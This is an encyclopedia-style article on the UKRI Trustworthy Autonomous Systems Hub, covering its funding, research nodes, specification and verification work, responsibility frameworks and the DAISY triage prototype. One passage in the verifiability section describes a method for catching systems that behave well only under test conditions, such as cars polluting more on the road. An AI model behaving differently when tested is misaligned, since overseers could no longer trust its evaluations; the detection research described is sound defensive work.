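# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

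## How the hub was set up, to the end of 2020

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub was the coordinating centre of a £33 million British research programme on robots, driverless cars and decision-making software. Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Southampton, directed it, and Derek McAuley at the University of Nottingham and Luc Moreau at King's College London led the partner teams. The hub was announced in June 2020 with funding for up to four years (University of Nottingham, *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, 8 June 2020). Work was due to start that September, according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from Horizon Digital Economy Research, a Nottingham research institute.

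The money came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British research through its councils. One of those councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran the programme.

### Autonomous, trustworthy, trusted

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn, 2022) defines an autonomous system as one that involves software, machines and people and can act with little or no human supervision. Examples include a thermostat that learns what temperature a household likes and a satellite navigation system that picks a new route after a missed turn. A washing machine is not autonomous, because it follows fixed rules in a closed drum and its owner knows what it will do next. Ramchurn drew this contrast in November 2020 in *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, an episode of the hub's Living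 With AI Podcast. He also described a study of the Nest learning thermostat in which people turned the learning feature off. The device was choosing one temperature for a whole family, whose members want different temperatures.

The hub called an autonomous system trustworthy if its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones. A trusted system is one that people rely on, whether or not it deserves their trust. The podcast's host, Sean Riley, gave the example of a Whirlpool tumble dryer with a fault that could start a fire. People still trusted their dryers, which Joel Fischer, a Nottingham researcher on the panel, put down to long experience with a machine whose workings seem simple. Dryers aren't autonomous, but trust can also be misplaced in autonomous systems such as driverless cars, because good publicity can raise trust without any improvement to the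 system. Engineers can also make a system safer without increasing people's trust in it.

Riley also asked whether the hub wanted a certificate for trustworthy systems. Ramchurn knew many people who would like a kite mark, the British stamp for tested products, and hoped to see some form of certification within four years. But he doubted that testing the technology would be enough, because a system can pass every test and still fail once people start making decisions around it or somebody exports it to a country with different rules. On this view, a system's trustworthiness depends on its setting, which is a large part of why the programme wanted lawyers and social scientists alongside engineers.

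### From a "Big Idea" to a funded programme

The programme began as a submission to EPSRC's Big Ideas scheme, through which researchers propose subjects for which the council might seek extra government money. Most submissions never become programmes. According to UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative*, this one secured £33 million from the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million UKRI fund for work across disciplines. EPSRC expects to award any grants resulting from a submission in open competition, though it acknowledges that the original submitter is well placed to compete.

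Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), a consultancy's study of the whole fund, lists the programme in the fund's second wave at a cost of £33.9 million. It names four government departments as partners: the Cabinet Office (for national security), the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the Department for Transport. Two of the four deal with security or defence, so military interest in the programme predated any university grant. The same entry describes the research as a step to "de-risk this emerging technology".

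EPSRC then consulted academics, industry and government at an open meeting in October 2019, and invited outline bids for the hub by 12 December, according to the call text in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a notice from ARPAS-UK, the British drone industry's trade association. A second call, for the programme's research consortia, known as nodes, opened the same month, and the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) gives its deadline as 20 February 2020. Applicants therefore had to submit outlines months before UKRI announced who would coordinate the nodes.

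Some researchers were involved even earlier. In the University of York's *How has the research landscape for safe autonomous systems changed?*, Helen Niblock of EPSRC says that members of a York research programme on the safety of autonomous systems talked with the council while it was writing the business case, and that those talks influenced the funding programme's priorities and the topics of the nodes. York then won the node on resilience in open competition. Niblock presents this as a success, on York's own website, and a funder may properly ask specialists what needs studying. But at least one winner had helped choose the competition's topics, and an applicant in that position starts with a good idea of what the funder wants, however fair the judging.

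### The budget

UKRI originally planned seven nodes. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* lists their topics as trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation, with £20.5 million to share between them. In the autumn of 2020 UKRI announced six nodes, at Heriot-Watt, York, Lancaster, Bristol, Leicester and Edinburgh, with none on responsibility. In February 2021 it opened a separate £3 million call for up to four smaller grants on that topic (UKRI, 2021).

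| | Plan, December 2019 | Position, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | £11.7m | £11.7m |
| Nodes | seven, £20.5m | six, about £18m |
| Responsibility call | none | £3m |
| Total | £32.2m | about £32.7m |

The call very likely replaced the seventh node, since the topic is the same and £3 million is roughly what one node would have received. This is an inference. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2021) attributes the call to consultation with stakeholders and advice from the programme's advisory board, and does not mention an unfilled node. If the inference is right, responsibility lost the single large team that every other topic got, but gained several independent attempts to work out who answers for what an autonomous system does.

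The parts add up to between £0.3 million and £1.2 million less than the official totals, which range from £33 million to £33.9 million. Some of the difference may be due to rounding in the figure of "about £3 million" per node.

The hub's own figure is less certain. The call offered up to £11.7 million, and the £12 million in the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) is presumably the same sum rounded up. But Schneiders's *Selected projects*, a list on the website of one of the hub's researchers, gives £14,069,722. This could be the project's full economic cost, including all overheads, of which UKRI normally pays 80 per cent and the university the rest. The match is not exact, however, since £11.7 million is 80 per cent of £14.6 million. A later addition to the grant would also explain the £2.4 million difference,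 but the reason remains unsettled.

King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) puts the hub's budget for small outside grants at £4 million, while Stuart Middleton, a Southampton computer scientist on the hub's defence committee, gave it as up to £5 million in slides from early 2021. The 80 per cent rule accounts for the difference, because Middleton's figure is at full economic cost and 80 per cent of £5 million is £4 million.

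### How the hub was meant to work

The nodes were separate bodies with their own UKRI grants. The hub had to coordinate them without holding their purse strings, and it could direct money only through research of its own. Middleton's slides divide that research into four streams, each open to a wider circle of people than the one before:

- **Agile** projects were for the three hub universities and their partners. They let the hub start new work quickly when a need appeared, and the first of them held a kick-off meeting in February 2021.
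- **Integrator** projects drew in the wider network, including the nodes.
- **Pump-priming** projects were small, short grants, typically £50,000 to £150,000, open to any British research organisation through calls twice a year. They could be early-career trials of a concept, industry-led work, foundational research, staff exchanges or business incubators.
- **Grand challenges** were open to the world. Here the hub collected ideas, sifted them with the nodes and partners, and passed the best on to the other three streams or to UKRI as subjects for future calls.

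The hub expected to fund between 25 and 80 pump-priming projects over four years. This wide range seems to come from dividing £4 million by the largest and smallest grant sizes, which gives about 26 and 80 grants, so it is a poor guide to how many good proposals anyone expected.

Besides research, the hub ran an engagement programme for the public, policymakers and organisations that might adopt autonomous systems. It also ran a skills programme under Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist, with a network for doctoral students, internships and fellowships, and a "Syllabus Lab" to develop teaching material. Ramchurn considered the skills work unusual for a research grant of this kind and thought it the part most likely to outlast the funding, because the people it trained would go on to build the systems. Interest was patchy at first. Naiseh and colleagues report that 40 experts came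 to the opening session of a skills workshop in September 2021 and only 14 stayed to work on the skills and courses. Other sessions were running at the same time, which may fully explain the drop.

More than 60 partners had signed up by the launch. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* lists BAE Systems, Boeing, QinetiQ and Thales from defence and aerospace, AXA and JP Morgan from finance, and IBM and Microsoft Research from technology, along with the BBC, Shell, Siemens and Unilever. Ramchurn hoped to double the number of partners, and by February 2021 there were 78. The hub divided its work into seven sectors: vehicles, healthcare, manufacturing, finance, connected devices, the creative industries, and defence and security. Committees of sector leads oversaw them. The defence committee's five members were Hector Figueiredo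 of QinetiQ, Alec Banks of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm) and three academics.

### Earning trust or raising adoption

The people who launched the hub wanted autonomous systems to deserve trust and wanted people to use them. In the University of Southampton's launch statement, Anna Angus-Smyth, then head of artificial intelligence and robotics at EPSRC, said that making the systems more trustworthy would lower the barriers to their adoption. Nadhim Zahawi, the business minister, focused on adoption, calling the programme "essential in increasing people's confidence" so that automated cars could become part of everyday life. When UKRI first announced the programme, it spoke of "tearing down barriers" that can keep society from trusting and using such systems, a phrase quoted in Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic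 Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’*. Horizon Digital Economy Research opens its description of the hub with genetically modified crops and fracking, two industries that faced public hostility.

These aims are compatible as long as the systems turn out well. They conflict when research finds that a system does not deserve trust, because the right result is then less adoption, at least for a while. Ramchurn's measures of success in the podcast hardly allowed for that outcome. They included influence on government policy, systems that industry finds safe to deploy at scale, and drones with permission to fly in civilian airspace. He also wanted systems to benefit people at the margins of society, which is a different kind of test. On the same episode Christine Evers, a Southampton computer scientist, spoke of a need to "overcome the distrust" that decades of films had created.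 That treats distrust as a mistake to correct, which some of it may be, but some may also be a sound judgement about a particular product.

UKRI holds that trust has to follow from the evidence. In its 2021 call, it asked for systems that are "demonstrably trustworthy" and subject to meaningful oversight, and that can be adopted "legitimately" as well as more effectively. Public Policy Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* lists, among the hub's tasks, telling government, industry and the public about the risks they may be exposed to. Ramchurn also wanted an open debate about what people give up when they hand over control. The design therefore left room for unwelcome findings. Its weak point is the assumption that the public will notice good evidence and respond to it. Paurav Shukla, a marketing professor on the podcast panel, disagreed with that assumption because, in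 his experience, the product that people trust beats the one with the better design. The tumble dryer example also supports his view.

The published criticism closest to the hub concerns defence. *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) examined military ties at 13 institutions for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a network that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The institutions included Southampton, as well as Bristol and Edinburgh, which each had a node. The report found 65 research programmes whose results could be used in such weapons or help their development, and it criticised weak ethics rules and a lack of openness. It objected to universities' ties with the defence sector rather than to the aim of raising trust. However, one of its criteria for a medium risk rating was work that "might contribute to legitimising the future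 use of autonomous weapons systems", which could include research into how soldiers come to trust machines, whatever the researchers intend. The ratings are rough because they were based on public information that was often thin, and the campaign offered to review any of them if it learned more.

Griffiths and colleagues quote the British government's position that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that people will stay involved whenever it deploys weapons with some autonomy. Ramchurn had said in 2020 that the programme should openly discuss difficult questions, including whether to allow "killer robots", who should decide, and what a country needs to defend itself against adversaries who might use them.

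## What the nodes and responsibility projects found, 2020 to 2024

Engineers can check a machine only against a specification, a detailed statement of what the machine should do. Specifications are hard to write for systems that learn, adapt or work among people, and all six nodes ran into this difficulty. Researchers from across the programme held a workshop on it in September 2021. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) lists ten open challenges drawn from the discussion.

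One of their examples is a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. An engineer gives this requirement to a synthesiser, a program that tries to build a controller guaranteed to meet a specification. The synthesiser reports that no such controller exists, because the specification allows a wall to move and hit the robot. Once the engineer adds that walls stay still, the synthesiser can find a controller. A human worker would not need to be told this. People leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them, and nobody knows how many are missing from a driverless car's specification.

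The assumptions that engineers do write down can also be wrong. The Highway Code, the British rulebook for road users, tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. An engineer turning this into instructions for a car has to assume something about how other drivers behave, and the case for the car's safety weakens whenever they behave differently. Rule 163 tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left-hand lane "as soon as you can" without cutting in. Driving instructors spend much of their time teaching what such phrases mean in particular situations.

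A self-driving car might follow every safety rule and still drive badly. In a market square full of pedestrians, the safest car would wait until the way was completely clear, while a human driver would creep forward. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that there is no written standard for the social norms involved. Their paper describes the problems but doesn't test any solutions. According to King's College London's *Trustworthiness by design*, a version later appeared in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*.

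### Verifiability

Mohammad Mousavi led the verifiability node, from Leicester when UKRI made the award and later from King's College London. The University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* lists Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock as leaders alongside him. The node studied how developers can produce evidence that a system deserves trust. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, want evidence both that a system works reliably and that its decisions serve its users, a property they call "beneficiality". They illustrate the difference with the robot in *The Terminator*, since people would prefer a harmful robot to break down.

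No single technique can establish both, so the node combined mathematical proof, simulation, physical tests, and monitors that check a system while it runs. Each technique has its own notation, and much of the node's effort went into a shared mathematical basis that would let engineers use results from one technique in another. The researchers tried their ideas on a firefighting drone and on a robot arm that helps people dress.

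Biewer, Mousavi and others published one of the node's methods in 2022. It is meant to catch systems that behave well only under test conditions, such as cars that pollute more on the road than the law allows. The tester first records a reference run, for example a car's speed and emissions during the official test cycle. The tester then sets limits on how far a second drive may depart from the reference and still count as similar, and on how far its emissions may then differ. If the second drive stays within the first limit but its emissions exceed the second, the software is probably treating the official test as a special case. The method compares the two drives because either might look normal by itself. If the tester sets the limits too generously, the method will miss cheating.

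Mousavi and colleagues report no detection rates for this method, and most of the results they list are languages, definitions and algorithms. Their larger aim was a "verified autonomy store", where developers could get components that had been checked on submission and would be checked again after every update. In 2023 this was still a long-term vision. The node had a more immediate effect on technical standards, because its members helped design two for the engineering body IEEE, one on transparency and one on fail-safe design. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, partly funded by the node's grant, still found in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that autonomous systems challenge existing verification practice.

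### Resilience

Radu Calinescu's node at York studied how systems can cope with disruption and change. It brought together computer science, engineering, law, mathematics, philosophy and psychology from five universities to build a toolbox for engineers, according to the University of York's *UKRI trustworthy autonomous systems node in resilience*. Of its tools, other researchers have most visibly taken up a method for writing social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) rules, which Townsend, Calinescu and others at York set out in 2022.

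The process begins with a list of what the robot can do and sense. Lawyers, ethicists and other specialists then write rules in the form "when this happens, do that", and add exceptions with the word "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. Under a further exception, it should open them anyway if the user is highly distressed.

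Next, an engineer puts the rules into a small formal language, and software checks them for conflicts. One rule in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall. Suppose another rule forbids calls without the user's consent. If the user is unconscious, the robot cannot obey both. SLEECVAL, a tool that York researchers published in 2023, translates the rules into a mathematical language for timed events. A second program searches the possible sequences of events for one in which the rules conflict. If it finds one, the specialists revise the rules and run the check again.

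Rules that don't conflict can still have other faults. The software in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) also checks whether a rule set contains redundant rules, prevents the robot from doing its job, or permits something the specialists wanted to rule out. That last check works only if somebody has thought of the unwanted behaviour and written it down, which is another form of the moving-walls problem. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this problem by using language models to supply the common-sense connections that rule-writers leave unstated.

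Later work has also found a fault in the logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* objects that earlier versions treated "unless" as "or". Let p stand for "the robot opens the curtains", q for "the user is undressed" and r for "the user is highly distressed". With two exceptions, the rule can then become either

p ∨ q ∨ r

or

(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". These are not equivalent. If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the first formula is true and the second is false, so one version permits what the other forbids. The proposed repair is to write the exceptions as a chain, each with its own response. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) had already offered a different translation, into classical logic, so that a robot could work out its obligations while running.

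The procedure's main attraction is that people who don't program can take part, but they seem to need help with the results. The 2025 tool paper says that lawyers, ethicists and regulators can use the rule language but find the clashes that SLEECVAL reports hard to interpret, so it uses a language model to explain them. Use of the rule language has still spread. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies it to human values more broadly, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents, with an assistive robot called ALMI as the example. The second paper says developers should conclude that a compliant agent is infeasible if they can't find any workable combination of rules and capabilities.

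The node also worked on numerical guarantees. It part-funded *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), which presents a method for robots on missions such as underwater inspection and repair. The method combines engineers' prior knowledge with observations of the robot to estimate a range for how often each event occurs, including catastrophic failures that nobody has yet seen. It then uses those ranges to calculate a range for the probability that the mission succeeds. When evidence is thin, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may be too wide to settle whether the robot should carry on.

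### Governance and regulation

Subramanian Ramamoorthy led the governance and regulation node at Edinburgh from November 2020 to October 2024, with staff at five other universities, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Current research projects*. Its premise was that people should design a system alongside the rules for governing it. *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*, a page from the Edinburgh research institute Design Informatics, lists the Civil Aviation Authority, BAE Systems, NVIDIA and Thales among the partners. The node planned to work with such partners to follow real systems through the regulatory process.

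One of its methods was to read a draft law as a set of design problems. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) identifies the duties that the European Union's proposed AI Act of 2021 would place on makers of high-risk systems, such as managing risk, controlling the quality of data and providing for human oversight. For each duty, it considers what specialists in human-computer interaction could contribute. Their work is useful for oversight, for example, because a designer decides what the person supervising a machine sees on the screen and how long they have to step in. The paper's argument is based on the legal text, not on experiments, and the EU later amended the draft.

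In "AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk", one of the outputs that Design Informatics lists, the same three researchers then examined how a regulator, a developer and a cyber-security expert each recognise and handle risk in practice. They found that this work depends on everyday habits and local knowledge that general frameworks, such as impact assessments and international standards, leave out. The study had too few participants to show how common such gaps are.

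Abeywickrama and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the governance challenge of the joint specification paper. They argue that most failures come from mistakes in the "outer loop", the people and organisations that design and deploy a system, and that regulators should therefore start by mapping who is responsible for what. They offer no count of failures to support "most". Their point about fairness is better supported, since fairness has several competing definitions that a single system cannot always satisfy at once. If a regulator requires fairness without choosing a definition, nobody can be sure that a system meets the requirement.

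### Functionality

Shane Windsor's TAS Functionality Node at Bristol worked on systems whose functions change during use, including soft robots and robot swarms. Such changes matter most for certification, because the aviation standards that the joint specification paper reviews assume that engineers fix the requirements before a system enters service, and none covers the learning software now in development for drones. In its closing statement, the node reported as a key finding that evolving functions affect how people need to specify, design, verify and regulate a system.

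In 2020, many people told Ramchurn they wanted a kite mark for trustworthy systems. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) sketched something close to one in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*. They reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the qualities they found into eight groups: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ease of regulation and ethics. In their proposed assessment, interested parties choose the qualities that matter for a given system and rate the risk of each. Assessors then find suitable standards, test each quality, check whether the results agree and display them. A system that falls short goes back for redesign, and one that passes may need monitoring in service.

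A star rating sums up the result for the public:

| Level | Evidence required | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | One assessment method and minimum compliance with standards | Low risk only |
| Middle | One or two methods, the recommended level of compliance, and an attempt to bring users' trust into line with what the system merits | Low to moderate risk |
| Highest | At least two different methods, full compliance, and extensive work on users' trust | Any risk |

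The stars reward variety of evidence, which is sensible because two independent methods are less likely to miss the same problem. Much of the assessment still depends on judgement. The interested parties, including the developer, decide which qualities count and how serious a failure would be. They would also have to agree on how to measure fairness and cooperation, because no settled standard exists. The scheme has no general rule for cases where improving one quality worsens another, as safety and progress conflict in the market square. Chance and colleagues present the scheme as a vision and use an invented robot swarm to illustrate how results would be displayed.

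### Security

Neeraj Suri of Lancaster led the security node until March 2024, when Corinne May-Chahal took over. Cranfield University was the partner. The node's final report, TAS-S (2024), counts 34 researchers and 62 publications, which had been cited 219 times by 3 October 2024, or about 3.5 times each. Several papers it describes were still under review or unfinished.

Its most specific technical result is a method for inferring what a drone is trying to do when it doesn't cooperate with the authorities. The method combines the physics of how a drone steers with machine learning, and it improved on traditional methods by 48.28 per cent. That is a relative gain, so an airport couldn't use it to judge how often the system would be right. The node also devised a way for drones in a swarm to make shared encryption keys. Drones that fly together continually adjust to one another, and they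 can derive a key from aspects of this coordination that an outsider cannot observe.

The node's social scientists studied people's attitudes to autonomous systems and found that trust in the systems correlated with experience and with trust in regulators and manufacturers. People worried about poor testing, hacking, lost jobs and unpredictable events such as severe weather. The correlation doesn't show which kind of trust comes first, but it complicates the programme's hope that good evidence about a machine would be enough to win people over.

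Another strand reviewed electronic stability control, which helps drivers to avoid skids. Estimates of its effect ranged from 38 to 77 per cent fewer crashes, depending on the researchers' methods, and crashes were already falling before carmakers introduced it. Because the benefit of even this established device is hard to measure, early safety figures for driverless cars deserve caution. The node also contributed to ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics in automated vehicles published in August 2023, and produced Mindgard, a spin-out company that works on AI security.

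### Trust

Helen Hastie's node at Heriot-Watt, with partners at Imperial College London and Manchester, studied how people come to trust a robot, keep trusting it, and regain trust after something goes wrong. The researchers drew on psychology and cognitive science, and expected that robots would earn trust by making their actions transparent. Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* puts the award at £3.8 million, which is presumably the full economic cost of the usual grant of about £3 million.

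Yiannis Demiris of Imperial, one of the node's academics, also co-wrote the joint specification paper. Its challenge on trust concerns robots that help people over long periods. For example, a child with a disability who uses a powered mobility device will gain skills and need less help, or a different kind. The robot's model of the child then becomes out of date, suddenly or gradually, and the robot has to learn the change from sparse, noisy sensor readings. It could hold the child back by helping too much or put the child in danger by helping too little. Abeywickrama and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

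Hastie's team hoped that transparency would "instil trust" in users, but an explanation that reveals a robot's limits may rightly make people trust it less.

### Responsibility

Grants from the separate 2021 responsibility call were worth £400,000 to £700,000 each and ran for 30 months from January 2022. UKRI wanted methods for tracing who is responsible for a system's decisions and failures, and told applicants not to propose general work on responsible research. The funded projects included *Making Systems Answer* at Edinburgh, *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* at York and *Computational Agent Responsibility*. According to Autonomy and Verification, a Manchester research group, the last project aimed to develop an account of responsibility that philosophers could defend and programmers could implement and verify.

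The York project produced *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the sentence "A is responsible for O", where A is an actor and O an occurrence. It follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsible": causal, role, liability and moral. UKRI had suggested the same four as possible topics in its call.

Porter and colleagues apply them to an invented accident at sea. A remote operator on shore sees that a crewless ship is on course to hit another vessel, but loses the connection before acting. The ship switches to autonomous control. It is raining hard, and salt covers the ship's badly maintained cameras. The collision-avoidance software fails to identify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die.

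- **Causal responsibility** belongs to anything that is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The lost connection, the dirty cameras, the software's failure and the earlier decision to approve the software can all qualify, and the test does not rank them.
- **Role-responsibility** covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The example assumes legal duties for the operator, the shipowner, the shipbuilder, the communications provider and the makers of the sensors and the software. The software itself has only tasks.
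- **Liability** for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. Tracing the software's failure back to a company may be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to sue over the cameras. Who pays may then depend on what is easiest to prove.
- **Moral responsibility** requires that the actor was a cause, could in practice have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The operator could not send a command over a dead connection and so isn't to blame for that. If the operator could have warned the other crew and didn't, that is a separate failure, and blame may be fair.

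These distinctions help to show when the person nearest the machine is blamed too much. Porter and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. But she alone bore criminal liability, and prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite well-documented engineering failures. Separating the senses of responsibility draws attention to the company's omissions, including inadequate risk controls and a weak safety culture.

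Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can't be morally responsible because it cannot choose to act otherwise. This is the mainstream position, but it is a philosophical commitment that can be disputed. They also don't say when engineers have done enough, given that no learned classifier will recognise every obstacle. Someone, probably a regulator, has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable before anyone can say that a shipbuilder breached its duty. In work dated 2025, Ryan and colleagues applied the framework to a second kind of harm, bias in a machine-learning model.

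## Projects the hub paid for, 2021 to 2024

The hub announced one of its pump-priming calls on 2 August 2021. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme*, the call offered eight to ten grants of the usual £50,000 to £150,000, each covering 80 per cent of a project's full cost. Bids were due by 24 November, and the winners had to start between 1 March and 1 April 2022 and finish in 12 months. The hub wanted interdisciplinary teams, particularly ones with people from the social sciences, arts and humanities.

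It is unclear how many projects the hub funded in total. It had expected to award 25 to 80 pump-priming grants over its life, and this call could fund ten at most. Its March 2024 showcase had 26 booths, but at least one belonged to a node and another to the skills programme. The total would also depend on what counts as a project, because some of the hub's awards were far below the range of the 2021 call. Schneiders lists £14,000 for a study of how far people rely on legal advice from a language model, and £18,149.50 for a system that would assess patients' pain from sound.

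### A robot for emergency triage

DAISY, the Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage, is a prototype meant to take over part of the work of sorting emergency patients by urgency (triage). Researchers at York and Southampton developed it with York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals, an NHS trust. It belonged to the second pump-priming round, and its closing workshop in March 2023 fits the timetable of the 2021 call. In *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues (2023) acknowledge funding from York's resilience node and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in addition to the hub's.

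A robot guides the patient through questions on a touchscreen about their age, sex, medical history, symptoms and the part of the body affected. The patient then uses connected devices to measure temperature, blood pressure, pulse and other vital signs. A program called dAvInci compares the answers and readings with rules written by an emergency clinician. It produces a report of possible conditions, tests, referrals and simple treatments such as painkillers, and a clinician accepts, changes or discards each suggestion.

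The rule for meningitis shows how the program works. DAISY suggests meningitis when

(head ∨ neck) ∧ ((headache ∧ vomiting) ∨ rash ∨ photophobia) ∧ (at least two of T, P, R),

where photophobia is discomfort in bright light, T is a temperature below 36°C or above 37.9°C, P is a pulse above 90 beats a minute and R is more than 20 breaths a minute. Take a patient with symptoms in the head, a rash, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100. That patient meets the rule. With a normal pulse and normal breathing, the same patient would not, because only one of the three measurements is abnormal. A doctor can read such a rule and see why DAISY made a suggestion, which is harder with a model that learned from data. But DAISY will miss whatever the rules leave out.

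Real hospital records were a poor basis for testing DAISY. According to the University of York's *Outcomes*, they contained gaps and errors, and gave the final diagnosis rather than the triage assessment the team needed. The team's emergency clinician invented 6,237 patients instead. The team's medical expert checked DAISY's reports on them by hand, and the published accuracy is 81.74 per cent.

That figure apparently describes individual suggestions, because it is based on 16,995 out of 20,790, and 20,790 is more than three for every patient. The share of patients whose whole report was correct is unknown and could be a good deal lower. The invented patients were also too healthy in two respects. All of them had blood oxygen above 95 per cent, and none had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90, although low values of either are warning signs that triage should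 catch. The team also produced the rules and the patients itself, and did its own marking.

Twelve people with a background in computer science also tried the prototype and rated it on a five-point scale. They found it easy to enter information (4 out of 5), but leaned towards needing technical help with the medical devices (3.42) and gave the system's reliability a neutral 3. Patients may well find the devices harder to use than these testers did. The University of York notes that hair can spoil a forehead temperature reading and that people misuse blood-pressure monitors.

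Townsend, Plant and colleagues (2023), in *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*, interviewed nine NHS practitioners, who were mostly favourable towards DAISY. They hoped it would shorten waits and identify very sick patients earlier. They expected it to serve as a back-up, wanted to know the grounds for its suggestions, and worried that a failure would damage their own reputations. DAISY was still under development, so all nine had to imagine working with it. The interviews took place in July and August 2022, after ethics approval in June, so at least two months of the 12-month grant had passed before the first interview. The York team found that getting approval even for interviews and questionnaires took significant effort.

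Patients first used DAISY in a hospital study in February 2025, almost two years after the project's closing workshop. According to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025), a legacy from Elsie May Sykes to the hospital charity made the pilot possible. The study's entry in ISRCTN, a public register of clinical research, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), also lists EPSRC as a funder and includes a hub grant code. It doesn't show how the cost was split between them.

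The plan was to recruit 100 patients over five months at Scarborough Hospital. Recruitment ran until 31 March 2026 and reached 156. Each patient was to spend no more than half an hour with DAISY in a private cubicle, with an observer present, and then return to the same place in the queue. Clinicians based treatment only on their own diagnosis, so a mistake by DAISY was not supposed to affect anyone's care.

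This study can show whether patients accept DAISY and how often its report agrees with a clinician. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether DAISY shortens waits or makes treatment safer. Somewhat oddly, the main objective is acceptability to patients, but the primary outcome is whether DAISY generates a report, and the satisfaction survey is secondary. An earlier version of the ISRCTN entry gave 30 June 2026 as the intended publication date. The register held no results when the entry last changed in April 2026, and none seem to have appeared since. DAISY therefore remains a research prototype, though the project led to a doctoral studentship at York on adding observations such as a patient's cough or complexion.

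Other triage systems have more evidence behind them, but still not enough for routine use. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the models had a pooled AUC of 0.874, meaning that a patient who went on to deteriorate or need critical care would get a higher risk score than one who did not about 87 per cent of the time. DAISY's 81.74 per cent measures something else, so the two figures can't be compared. Ashour and El-Banna still call for studies at several hospitals, and for checks on how well the models work for different groups of patients, before any hospital uses them routinely.

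### Trust in whoever deploys the robot

Most research on trust in robots considers a user and a robot. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad Model*, add the deployer, meaning whoever the user holds responsible for the robot, such as an employer, a hospital or a research team. Users can often judge for themselves whether a robot is reliable, but it is harder to judge whether it is benevolent, because its friendly manner may reflect the deployer's intentions or hide them.

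Hub money supported the paper, according to White Rose Research Online's *Items where Funder is TRUSTWORTHY AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS HUB* (2025). *User, Robot, Deployer* (2021) set out the model in September 2021, before the grants that began in 2022.

Cameron and colleagues rely mainly on a comparison of three attempts to run the same experiment, in which volunteers guide a robot arm to pull bolts out of narrow tubes. University staff and students saw little risk in it and took part. At a manufacturing firm with no union, workers feared they could lose their jobs over a poor score. The researchers held workshops with them on safer ways to work with robots, and promised that the firm would see only combined results. The workers then agreed to take part, although the robot and the task had not changed. The third attempt was at a unionised aerospace firm already in dispute with its workforce over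 automation. Workers there dismissed the researchers' assurances of independence, and the study never began.

This is weak evidence for the model, because the three groups differed in many ways besides their opinion of management, and the third produced no measurements. An evaluation found that the workshops considerably improved attitudes to this kind of robot, but the workshops also let people think through how they would use one. That may have contributed as much to the improvement as any change in whom they saw as the deployer.

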